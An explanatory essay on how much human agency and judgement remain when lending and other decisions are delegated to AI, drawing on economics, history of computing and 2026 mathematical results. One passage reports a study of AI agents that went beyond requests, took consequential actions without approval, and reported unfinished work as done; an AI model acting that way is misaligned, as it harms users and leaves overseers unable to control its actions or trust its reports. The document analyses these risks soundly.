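# Human agency and judgement when decisions are delegated to AI

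## What is being handed over when a decision is delegated to AI?

Delegation means giving another party a task and some freedom over how to do it. Patients delegate to surgeons, shareholders delegate to directors, and people now also delegate to artificial intelligence (AI). AI software scores borrowers, prices advertisements and trades shares, and newer systems carry out long tasks from a single instruction. Economists, psychologists and lawyers disagree about how much of the decision-making stays with the person who gave the instruction.

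A person who delegates a decision to AI may keep or lose agency, the capacity to form one's own aims, act on them and change course. Agency does not require doing everything alone. *Two models for agentic AI*, an opinion piece in Gulf Times, contrasts AI advisers with autonomous systems that decide on people's behalf, and favours the advisers. It argues that making decisions and thinking about their outcomes affirms a person's sense of agency and purpose, even when the inputs and advice come from a machine. On this view, people lose that affirmation when the machine also makes the decision, however good the decision is.

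Bank lending is a convenient example because banks have used statistical scores for decades and are now trying several degrees of delegation at once. A loan officer might, for instance, be reviewing an application from a bakery that wants to borrow £100,000 to open a second shop.

### The parts of a decision

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. The officer's data are the bakery's accounts, its tax filings and its record with other lenders. She uses these to predict whether the bakery will repay, since they define prediction as using information one has to estimate information one lacks. Judgement is working out what the possible outcomes are worth and which action to take given the prediction. The action is approving the loan and paying out the money, or sending a letter of refusal.

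An example with invented figures shows why prediction and judgement are separate. Suppose the bank earns £8,000 if the bakery repays and loses £40,000 if it defaults, and the officer puts the chance of default at 10%. Lending then brings in £7,200 on average (90% of £8,000) and costs £4,000 on average (10% of £40,000), so she lends. Now suppose she thinks a default would do more harm than the bank's books record, because the owner has pledged the family home, and she counts it as a loss of £80,000. The average cost rises to £8,000 and she refuses, although her prediction is still 10%. The risk of default below which she would lend has fallen from one in six to one in eleven, and she could not work out which limit is right from data on past borrowers, however much she had.

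ICAEW's *AI is not magic*, an extract from the same three economists' book *Prediction Machines* (2018), illustrates the point with two walkers who both expect a one-in-four chance of rain. They can rationally make different choices about taking an umbrella because one minds carrying it more than the other. The economists wrote then that judgement, data and action remained "for now, firmly in the realm of humans", with only prediction passing to machines. Banks have since begun to hand over data collection and, for some routine transactions, action as well. Some economists still expect judgement to stay with people, based on a model of how prediction and judgement affect each other's value.

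A fifth part of the decision is responsibility for the loan. If the bakery fails, or if the bank has turned away a sound business for a bad reason, a customer, a manager or a regulator will want an explanation and perhaps a remedy. Handing over the other four parts does not automatically transfer this responsibility. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), counts splitting up a job and handing out the pieces as delegation only if someone also assigns authority and responsibility for the result. A bank can easily hand out the work and forget to assign either.

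### One loan at four stages

The amount of the officer's work that goes to the machine varies a great deal. In *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, slides for the American Economic Association's annual meeting, Korinek (2026) describes four stages: AI as calculator, adviser, delegated agent and autonomous actor.

When AI is used as a calculator, the person hands over only the computation. A loan officer enters the loan amount, the interest rate and the term into a spreadsheet, which returns a repayment schedule. She still gathers the documents, assesses and weighs the risk herself, makes the decision, signs it and answers for the outcome.

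When AI acts as an adviser, it recommends a decision and a person approves it. Korinek puts credit scoring in this category. The loan officer opens the bakery's file and finds that it already contains an estimated risk of default and a suggested answer. She no longer makes the prediction herself, and AI is taking over much of the data work too. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), AI tools now score business borrowers and draft the memos that loan committees read, often at banks that have not updated their own rules accordingly. At the Canadian-American bank TD, an AI agent follows up on missing documents and verifies the data in mortgage applications (Crosman, *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*, 2026).

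The State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, used AI and digital records to underwrite nearly ₹1 trillion of loans to smaller businesses in its 2026 financial year, with each loan worth up to ₹50 million, according to Mint's *SBI uses AI to underwrite nearly ₹1 trillion of MSME loans* (2026). Relationship managers used to spend much of their time collecting information and doing the first analysis. Rama Mohan Rao Amara, a managing director, said they now mostly validate the model's output, including its stress tests. He also said that fewer borrowers in this portfolio fall behind on their payments. The managers still judge each case, act on it and take responsibility for it, but a machine has put the case together.

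With AI as a delegated agent, the person sets the objective and the system decides. Korinek's present-day examples are algorithmic trading and advertisement pricing. At the bank, the officer might instruct a system to lend £20 million to small firms this quarter while keeping expected defaults under 3%. The system then collects the documents, estimates the risks, accepts or refuses each application, and pays out the loans. The officer handles the exceptions that come back to her and looks at the totals, but she may never see the bakery's application.

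Banks have reached this stage for small, uniform decisions. The State Bank of India lets AI process cheques of up to ₹10,000, about a quarter of its cheque volume, with minimal human intervention, and a control unit checks samples of them. It is harder to tell whether larger decisions, such as company loans, have reached it too. In the Reuters interview *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes*, the bank's technology chief, Marie-Jeanne Deverdun, said that AI had cut some lending decisions for smaller companies from weeks to minutes. She also said that the bank monitors and controls its agents on an internal platform. It is unclear from the interview whether an employee approves each of those loans, but an employee who does so within minutes can hardly be redoing work that used to take weeks.

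When AI is an autonomous actor, it interprets or sets the objectives themselves. The bank might instruct it to manage business with small firms, leaving it to decide whether to lend more or less and what default rate the bank should tolerate. The officer, if the bank still has one, can switch the system off or change its instructions, and she may still be formally named as accountable. Korinek places frontier AI systems and artificial general intelligence in this category, with a question mark.

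He also says that "we are rapidly moving" from the second stage to the third. The slides contain no measurements of this, though the bank cases are consistent with it for routine transactions. The line between the third and fourth stages is less sharp than it appears in the scheme, because anyone given a general objective has to interpret it before acting on it.

### Automating a step and delegating a task

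A bank can take the loan officer out of a decision without giving a machine any discretion. Agrawal and colleagues point out that automating both the prediction and the decision requires someone to specify the desired action for every prediction the machine might return. For example, a bank might write a rule to approve each application with a risk of default below one in six and refuse the rest. Somebody at head office exercised the judgement in that rule once, in advance, for every applicant. The decision has passed from the officer to that colleague, whose rule the software applies.

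An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database, without instruction at each step. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) illustrates the kind of instruction developers have in mind with a challenge to make $1 million on a retail platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. The person who gives this instruction has not listed the steps and could not do so, because someone who could list them would have no reason to delegate.

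*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) contrasts older automated systems, which followed predefined workflows with a fixed set of possible actions, with agents, which act on loose instructions in ordinary language. A user who delegates to an agent therefore hands over "considerable discretion" along with the task. According to the paper, the agent exercises this discretion when it interprets the request and plans the work, when it chooses what to do along the way, and when it decides how to report back. If the officer tells an agent to deal with the bakery's application, the agent decides which documents matter, whether to query an odd figure in the accounts and whether to offer a smaller loan. It also writes the summary from which she learns what happened, so her knowledge of what it did depends partly on the agent itself.

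Delegation can go wrong even when the agent is able to do the job. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, set aside complaints that an agent was not capable enough, and found 4,367 that described a failure in how the agent handled the task. Agents had gone beyond the request, taken consequential actions without approval, or reported work as done when it was not. People post about whatever annoys them, so the count does not show how common such failures are. In a follow-up study, 73 experienced users rated the failures they considered most severe as the hardest to notice.

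How much this matters depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues list features that should govern how freely a person delegates, including whether anyone can undo the result and how easily anyone can check it. A draft memo about the bakery is easy to check and discard, since the officer can read it and throw it away. Paying out £100,000 is hard to undo because the bank cannot easily get the money back. The lending decision is also hard to check, since the bank may wait years to learn whether the loan was sound, and if it refuses the bakery, it will probably never find out.

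A bank could delegate much more to AI in late 2026 than it could to the chatbots of 2023. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The February figure counted only what agents did reliably, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Success also varies by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents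 complete alone 46% of the company's research tasks that take two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. Agents do worst on tasks that have no automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, and that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reports of these results call the missing ability "judgement", using the word more broadly than economists do, to mean good sense in general as well as the weighing of outcomes.

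### Who holds the decision

At the adviser stage the officer can still say no, and a bank may cite this as proof that she decides. But she may have only what economists call formal authority, the recognised right to make or overturn a decision, without real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) drew this distinction for human hierarchies, where a board formally answers to the shareholders but may be strongly influenced by top executives, who in turn often rubber-stamp the projects that their divisions send up.

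They explain that a superior can always reverse a subordinate, but has good reason not to if the subordinate knows much more about the matter and wants roughly the same thing, since a poorly informed veto might well make things worse. Overload also leads people to defer. If the officer has eighty files to clear in a day, each with a score and a recommendation, she will look hard at a few and sign the others. She has only formal authority over the files she merely signs, and *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) accordingly describes the machine as having real authority wherever the person does not monitor it. Her choice may be a sensible use of limited attention, and it may also be partly due to automation bias, the tendency to give automated output too much weight and to discount evidence against it.

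Companies and lawmakers often try to keep authority with people by requiring a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review, approve or be able to stop what the system does. The phrase covers very different amounts of control. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* distinguishes three uses. In the loosest, a person gives the instructions and the AI assists, so the officer would count as a human in the loop merely for having started the agent. In another, the system stops at key moments and hands over control, as OpenAI's browsing agent Operator did when a user had to enter a password or payment details. A lending agent could likewise stop before it pays out. In the third, a person reviews the finished work. In any of these positions, an officer might read the bakery's accounts and change the outcome, or might click through in seconds, and the bank would describe its procedure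 the same way in either case.

The disagreement about delegated decisions follows from these distinctions. According to the argument from inputs, people remain central to what AI does because it acts only on the goals, data and instructions they provide. Opponents focus on who controls the outcome. They answer that the officer could supply all of those inputs and keep the right to refuse, yet still have little influence over whether the bakery gets its loan.

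## Does an AI system only return what people put into it?

The argument that machines only return what people put into them is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She saw its job as helping people get at what they already knew.

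Lovelace explained in her notes that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, provided somebody knew which operations to carry out. Her main example was the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many parts of mathematics. Twenty-five cards specifying the operations would be enough to compute the sequence to any length. Whoever prepared the cards would have supplied the entire method but would not know the hundredth number until the engine produced it.

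### Turing on surprise and learning

Turing (1950) responded to Lovelace's remark in the paper that proposed the imitation game, his test of whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation. He agreed that the machines of her day gave her no reason to think otherwise. He answered a variant of her objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, by saying that machines frequently surprised him, mostly because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns it. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply by studying the earlier ones.

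Turing's reply to Lovelace is weaker than it looks. Delacroix objects in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality* that Turing replaced Lovelace's question, whether a machine can originate anything, with the question of whether it can surprise us. People fail to foresee many things, including the results of their own bad arithmetic, so their surprise doesn't show that anything original has happened.

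Turing gave a better answer to Lovelace later in the paper, where he described machines that learn. Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that this discussion is the key to Turing's response. Turing proposed writing a simple "child" program and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments that would make it more or less likely to repeat what it had just done. The programmer would fix the rules for learning, and the machine's other rules would change as it learned. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Turing thought Lovelace's description fitted ordinary calculations, where the programmer wants a clear picture of the machine at every step, but looked strange when applied to a machine being taught.

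Turing also saw how a teacher could make Lovelace's description true again. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), he said it would be easy to arrange a machine's experiences so that it grew into a form somebody had intended. He called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. For Turing, then, it mattered whether the teacher already had the result in mind, since teaching a machine did not by itself make Lovelace's description true.

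### Wiener and Samuel on the checkers program

Ten years later the dispute moved from what machines can originate to whether people can control them. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the saying that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. He objected above all to the inference that a machine made by people must stay under their control, and that they can interfere or change its policy whenever they like.

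Wiener's reasoning starts from programs that play checkers (draughts). A simple program scores each possible move by giving fixed weights to factors such as the pieces it would gain. A learning program also periodically reviews the record of past games and changes the weights to those that fit best with winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could clearly beat its programmer. The programmer had chosen the factors, but the program had derived the weights from past games, and Wiener concluded that the machine had escaped its maker's "completely effective control".

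Losing at checkers does a programmer no harm, so the argument also depends on speed. Wiener granted that people may in principle be able to understand anything a machine does eventually. But if understanding takes longer than the machine takes to do the task, human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant", just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before he can stop the car.

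A person with a working off switch must also know when to use it. Wiener compared an operator who lacks this knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he gets no information from his body about its position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

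Wiener wrote that where people cannot intervene in time, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. So he accepted that the purpose comes from people, and this was what worried him. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he had already predicted in a 1949 draft for *The New York Times* that machines would do what we ask, not what we ought to ask.

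Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had taught a computer to play checkers well enough to beat him, answered in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the main part of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", and that, except for occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

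*Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* article by Burck (1964), describes Samuel's position in more detail. By then Samuel's program consistently beat him. He attributed this to its memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years, and he insisted that it used only techniques people could know. He expected machines to rewrite their own rules and design better machines, but only after people had shown them how, and he concluded that people would necessarily stay in charge.

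Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of people. Researchers were already building "self-learning" devices modelled on nerve cells, but he thought this work was about as likely to produce such a machine as every American was to have a heart attack on the same night. The artificial neural networks behind today's AI descend from those devices, so Samuel's general rule was least certain for the kind of machine that people now use.

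Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about the facts than their language suggests. Wiener's bottle factory has no will, and the only intention involved is the owner's, as Samuel would have said, but the owner still discovers his mistake too late. Samuel (1981) was no less critical when he returned to the subject in comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers. He described Wiener's later fears as an "almost paranoid obsession" and complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings". The factory owner did fail, because he gave a bad instruction, but blaming him does not explain how he could have stopped the machine in time.

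### Tool or agent?

The same dispute has since returned as a question of whether AI is a tool or an agent. The historian Yuval Harari said on *The Daily Show* that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", the first technology able to make decisions and invent ideas by itself, and that it could take power away from people. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, calls this way of thinking erroneous but increasingly dominant. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on its own conduct, which machines currently cannot do. She considers AI a tool that people use to pursue their own goals. Citing Thomas Fuchs, she adds that when people speak of agency passing to machines, it actually passes to those who design and control the machines.

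Part of the disagreement is over the word "agent". A software engineer can call a program an AI agent without thinking that it has goals of its own, and Margaryan gives good reason to keep this use separate from the one that implies such goals. However, her definition does not answer Harari's point about power, since a person can lose power to a process that has no intentions, as the factory owner did. She also recommends that AI remain firmly under human control, which would be unnecessary if being a tool were enough to keep it there. Margaryan herself warns that people may become so dependent on these tools that their autonomy and agency diminish.

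### The argument in four premises

Lovelace, Samuel and Margaryan wrote about different machines, but a common argument can be put together from what they wrote:

1. An AI system acts only on its inputs.
2. People supply those inputs.
3. The inputs settle what the system does.
4. Whoever supplies what settles an outcome remains central to it.

The conclusion is that people remain central to everything AI does. Whether that is right depends largely on what counts as an input, and the bakery's loan application involves at least four kinds.

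| Input | In the lending case | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Lend £20 million to small firms, with expected defaults under 3% | The bank's managers |
| Training data | Records of past borrowers and, for a language model, a vast body of text | Very many people, almost none of whom had this loan in mind |
| Rule | Refuse any applicant whose risk of default is one in six or more | Someone at head office |
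| Prompt | "Deal with the bakery's application" | The loan officer |

The claim that a system acts only on its inputs holds only if "inputs" means everything that reaches the system, including things nobody chose to supply, such as an opponent's move or a sudden change in market prices. Turing also thought it wise to include a random element in a learning machine.

An AI system can also act on inputs that people did not supply. Samuel's program learned from positions that arose during play, which he had not selected. An agent working on a long task also generates many of its own instructions. Samuel would have called these subsidiary intentions, and the term fits when a rule leads from the main goal to a single next step. But a loose instruction leaves many next steps compatible with the goal. If the lending agent focuses on restaurants because their paperwork is quicker to process, its choice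 serves the officer's target, but she did not make that choice and might have rejected it.

The word "people" also shifts in meaning, from humans as a group to particular individuals. Even if people together wrote the training text, designed the learning procedure and set the goal, it does not follow that any one of them had much say over the bakery. The officer, for instance, supplied one sentence. If Fuchs is right that agency passes to designers and controllers, people as a group could remain central while the officer and the baker lose influence.

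The premise that inputs determine what the system does can mean two things. One is that the same model, given the same data, prompt and random numbers, would produce the same output. This is broadly correct for an ordinary digital computer, and Wiener did not need to deny it. The other is that somebody had already put the content of the output into the machine, which only returns it. Lovelace's Bernoulli numbers count against this second reading, though in her example a person had written out every operation. In 2026, AI systems produced two mathematical results for which nobody had written out the operations.

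### Two answers that nobody had supplied

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A carefully rescaled grid gives more, but the number of pairs still grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and for decades most mathematicians agreed.

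OpenAI (2026) reported in May that one of its internal models had proved Erdős wrong. For infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement of *n* points has at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs exactly one unit apart, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Erdős's grid can be described using whole numbers extended by the square root of −1. The model replaced these with much richer number systems, whose symmetries create many more unit distances. Specialists in algebraic number theory already knew the tools for showing that such systems exist, but were surprised that they applied to points in a plane.

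People contributed a good deal. Erdős supplied the question and the original construction, generations of number theorists supplied the tools, and OpenAI's staff tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems. According to Natural 20, a newsletter that draws on a report in *Scientific American*, the company's mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke gave the model the conjecture and asked whether Erdős was right. The model returned hundreds of pages of reasoning and calculation. The newsletter quotes the mathematicians' companion paper as saying that the model generated the proof "in one shot", and that people then improved the exposition with OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics or aim it at this problem in particular.

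Once the proof existed, outside mathematicians checked it, and Alon, Bloom and others produced a shorter and somewhat more general version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a computer-checked version, 14,831 lines long, that assumes only two results from earlier human work. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues then used similar techniques to solve the sum-product problem, which Erdős had posed in the 1970s.

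Mathematicians and commentators have argued over how to describe this division of labour. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, calls the proof AI-assisted. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) prefers "AI-generated", but allows that there may be a continuum between the two. The label matters little here, because nobody on either side thinks that a person supplied the answer. The prevailing opinion in the literature had been that Erdős was right, which was mistaken.

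Samuel's explanation of his checkers program does apply here in one respect, because the model used techniques that people knew, though with unusual persistence. Live in the Future reports Bloom's account that, to find the disproof, a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, be willing to bet against Erdős, think of moving his construction into general number systems, and know enough of the relevant theory to carry it through. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto told Scientific American that AIs "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians". But having all the necessary techniques in the literature is different from having the disproof, or human mathematicians would have found it long before.

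The other case, from July, concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps. A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. If a measure called its Jacobian determinant is never zero, points close to each other always land in different places. According to the conjecture, the whole map can then be reversed, so no two points anywhere land in the same place.

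Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables, which he had found using the company's model Claude Fable 5. The determinant of his map is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points to the same point. The formula fits on three lines and is quick to check, but it was hard to find. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calculates that 1,299 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish at once, while a general polynomial of the degree involved has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search would therefore have been very unlikely to find it. Mathematicians worked out a geometric explanation only afterwards, and Tao says that he still lacks a fully satisfactory account of one step.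 The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map by computer on the day of the announcement. They report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with "work leading to the map". That phrase doesn't specify how much Alpöge steered the model, so this is a less clear example of a machine working alone than the unit distance proof. But the answer was just as clearly new, because the problem had been open until that week and there was no answer for anyone to put in. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude about the counterexample a couple of days after the announcement, and it replied that none had been found. This reply proves little by itself, because a model can fail to recall something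 in its training data.

The two results refute the claim that AI only returns what people put into it, but they are poor evidence that people have lost control. A proof has no effect until somebody reads it, and mathematicians had all the time they needed to check these. Wiener, by contrast, worried about machines whose actions take effect before anyone has understood them.

### New answers and borrowed aims

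A defender of the argument can accept all this and reply that producing something new is different from having aims. The models did not choose to work on points in a plane or the Jacobian conjecture. OpenAI ended its announcement by writing that people choose the problems that matter and decide what to pursue next. Delacroix makes the philosophical version of this argument about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It made a move that no expert had anticipated and that forced experts to rethink the game, but she credits it only with operational autonomy, the sort that a pupil has after mastering long division. She argues that to originate something, it would have needed creative autonomy, the ability to interpret a set of expectations and make them its own.

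This is a good reply and fits both mathematical cases, but it narrows the argument from the claim that everything in the output comes from people to the claim that the aims do. Even the narrower claim needs care, because people's own aims may also come from outside them. Turing asked how people can be certain that their original work did not grow from seeds planted by teaching. Burck reports that the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought people no less determinate than computers, since genes program them at birth and experience does the rest. If aims that came from genes and schooling can still be a person's own, then a machine's aims are not disqualified just because they came from outside it. Margaryan's test avoids this problem because it is based on what a system can do, such as reflect on its own conduct. Under that test, the answer depends on evidence about particular systems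 and may change as they do. AI may also come to shape the aims that people bring to it.

If the defender is right that all the aims are human, it follows without any further premise that people are the causal origin of what AI does. But this conclusion is modest, since even Erdős, who died in 1996, is part of the causal origin of the 2026 disproof.

Showing that people helped cause an AI system's output is not enough to show that they are responsible for it. Parents help cause everything their adult children do, but nobody holds them responsible for all of it. The argument needs another premise, perhaps that the person could have foreseen the result or had agreed to answer for it. Courts and legislators have their own versions of this premise, and Samuel assumes some version of it when he writes of "man's failings". That assumption is often reasonable, since a bank that uses an AI agent to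 decide loan applications can foresee that some decisions will be bad, even if it cannot foresee which ones.

The claim that people are in control needs the most support. Someone who supplies a goal controls the outcome only if she can predict what the system will do with it, or can find out what it is doing in time to change it. A colleague at head office who writes the one-in-six rule meets the first condition, because he can work out the answer for any risk score before the software runs. Lovelace's description fits him, as does the economist Joshua Gans's view that the decider is always a person. The officer who tells an agent to lend £20 million has also supplied a goal, but she cannot predict which firms it will choose. If it pays the bakery before she has seen the file, changing her instructions will not stop that loan.

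## Why do some economists expect judgement to stay with people?

In *Prediction Machines*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. When something becomes cheap, people use more of it and want more of whatever goes with it. Spreadsheets took over the slow recalculation that bookkeepers did by hand, which made accountants and analysts far more productive. The economists expect cheap prediction to raise the value of judgement in a similar way, and they expect people to supply that judgement: "Prediction machines don't provide judgment. Only humans do". Their reason is that only people can say how much better one outcome would be than another.

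Gans (2025), in *The bubble risk in AI investment boom*, defended the same view against Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had described AI as a workforce that uses tools. Gans replied that someone must decide which errors are tolerable, which trade-offs matter and whether to accept what an AI system produces. He wrote that this may be a consumer, a frontline worker or a committee of engineers who build the decisions into a product, "but it is always a person". He thinks AI will behave more like a tool than a worker as long as this holds.

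These economists claim that judgement becomes more valuable as prediction improves, and that only people can supply it. They derive the first claim from mathematical models, where it holds for some kinds of judgement but not others, and they mostly assume the second.

### What better prediction does to the value of judgement

In their 2018 model, Agrawal and colleagues imagine a person choosing between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action always yields *S*. The risky action yields *R* in good conditions and *r* in bad ones, where *R* > *S* > *r*. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, and the average of *R* and *r* is less than *S*, so without more information she will choose the safe action. A prediction machine reveals the true conditions with probability *e* and otherwise provides no information.

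She needs judgement because the risky action may have features that nobody has written down. With probability *ρ*/2 it has a hidden benefit that adds *D* to the payoff in good conditions, and with the same probability it has a hidden cost that subtracts *D*. In the model, noticing hidden opportunities and noticing hidden costs are separate skills.

Suppose the officer can either invest the bank's money in government bonds or lend it to the bakery. The figures here are invented and in thousands of pounds. The bonds earn 4 (*S*), and the loan earns 10 if the second shop does well (*R*) and loses 6 if it fails (*r*). A hidden opportunity might be that a thriving bakery would bring its suppliers to the bank as customers, and a hidden cost might be that it would ruin the café across the road, which also borrows from the bank. Each would change the payoff by 8 (*D*), and each is present 20% of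 the time (*ρ* is 0.4).

Without any prediction, the loan is worth 2 on average, so the officer buys bonds and earns 4. If she notices the hidden opportunity, the loan is worth the average of 18 and −6, which is 6, so she lends and earns 2 more than she would from the bonds. This happens 20% of the time, so perfect skill at spotting opportunities is worth 0.4 on average. Perfect skill at spotting hidden costs is worth nothing, because she would refuse the loan anyway.

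With perfect prediction, she lends whenever she learns that the shop will do well, which is half the time. Noticing the hidden opportunity no longer helps, because she would have made that loan anyway. But a hidden cost cuts the payoff from 10 to 2, which is less than the bonds earn, so she gains 2 by noticing it and refusing the loan. A good forecast and a hidden cost coincide 10% of the time, so noticing hidden costs is worth 0.2 on average.

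| Quality of prediction (*e*) | Value of spotting hidden opportunities | Value of spotting hidden costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 (perfect) | 0 | 0.2 |

Judgement is valuable here only when it changes the officer's decision. An officer with no forecast refuses by default, so she benefits from finding reasons to lend. With a good forecast she lends by default, so she benefits from finding reasons to refuse. Agrawal and colleagues compare this with a result about irreversible investments, which is that a company benefits from waiting only if it might learn something that would make it give up the project.

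In the model, therefore, better prediction doesn't always make judgement more valuable. An officer who is perfect at spotting both opportunities and costs adds 0.4 to the bank's average payoff without prediction, but only 0.2 with perfect prediction. For someone equally good at spotting both, judgement gains value only if the possible loss, measured from the safe payoff, is more than twice the possible gain. Here the loss is 10 (from 4 to −6) and the gain is 6, so her judgement loses value. If a failed loan cost the bank 9 instead of 6, her judgement would add 0.1 without prediction and 0.2 with perfect prediction. Prediction also contributes far more than judgement in this example, since perfect prediction by itself raises the average payoff from 4 to 7. The calculation assumes that she examines every application, but if her attention is limited, she may do better to leave some to the machine.

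Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, reach a more favourable result by treating judgement as slow thinking. Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. If the bank knows whether the payment is fraudulent, the decision is obvious. If it is unsure, somebody has to work out how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer or let a fraud through, and this takes time. A prediction saves time because people need to think only about the situation they are in. Prediction and judgement therefore usually increase each other's value, except when judgement is so easy that people would have thought through every situation anyway.

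### Judgement and effort when the tools improve

Much professional work consists of improving something step by step, unlike a loan decision, which is made once. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models such step-by-step work. The title comes from Steve Jobs's remark that a computer does for the mind what a bicycle does for the legs. The economists distinguish the skill of carrying out a task from two kinds of judgement. Opportunity judgement is recognising that something is worth starting or improving, and payoff judgement is knowing which action is best in a given situation.

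Their first example is a product designer who gets computer-aided design software. At each step she spots a possible improvement with probability *γ*, and she stops the first time she fails to spot one. If each improvement is worth *M* after accounting for her effort, the process is worth *γM*/(1 − *γ*) on average. A designer with a *γ* of 0.5 makes one improvement on average, and one with a *γ* of 0.8 makes four. If the software raises *M* from 10 to 15, the first designer gains 5 and the second gains 20. Better tools therefore benefit people with good opportunity judgement more, provided the tools don't also change how well people spot improvements.

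People in the model also work less hard at each step once they have the tool. The tool does the easy part of the work, so an extra hour of human effort adds less than it did before. They are still better off, because they gain more from the tool and the saved effort than they lose by trying less.

Payoff judgement is less certain to benefit from AI. In the economists' example, a physician uses AI to diagnose patients. A better diagnosis is useless to her if she doesn't know how to treat the disease, so the tool is worth more to physicians with better payoff judgement. But this result depends on the diagnoses becoming more accurate even though she puts in less effort, and in the general model they may not. With one set of equations in the paper, the tool's help and the loss of effort cancel out exactly, so the chance of success stays the same however good the tool is.

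If effort falls far enough, the chance of success falls too, and better payoff judgement then makes the tool less valuable. Suppose a correctly analysed file is worth £100 to a loan officer who always knows what to do with it. Working alone, she analyses 80% of files correctly, and her effort costs £30 a file. With the tool she skims, gets 70% right and spends £5 of effort on each. Her average net benefit rises from £50 to £65 a file. For a colleague who works the same way but knows what to do only half the time, it rises from £10 to £30. The tool helps the better judge less because each additional mistake costs her more.

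In the model, the person who makes less effort also suffers from the mistakes, so she cuts back only when that is worthwhile overall. At a bank, the officer saves the effort but the bank and the bakery suffer from the mistakes, so she may cut back further than the bank would want.

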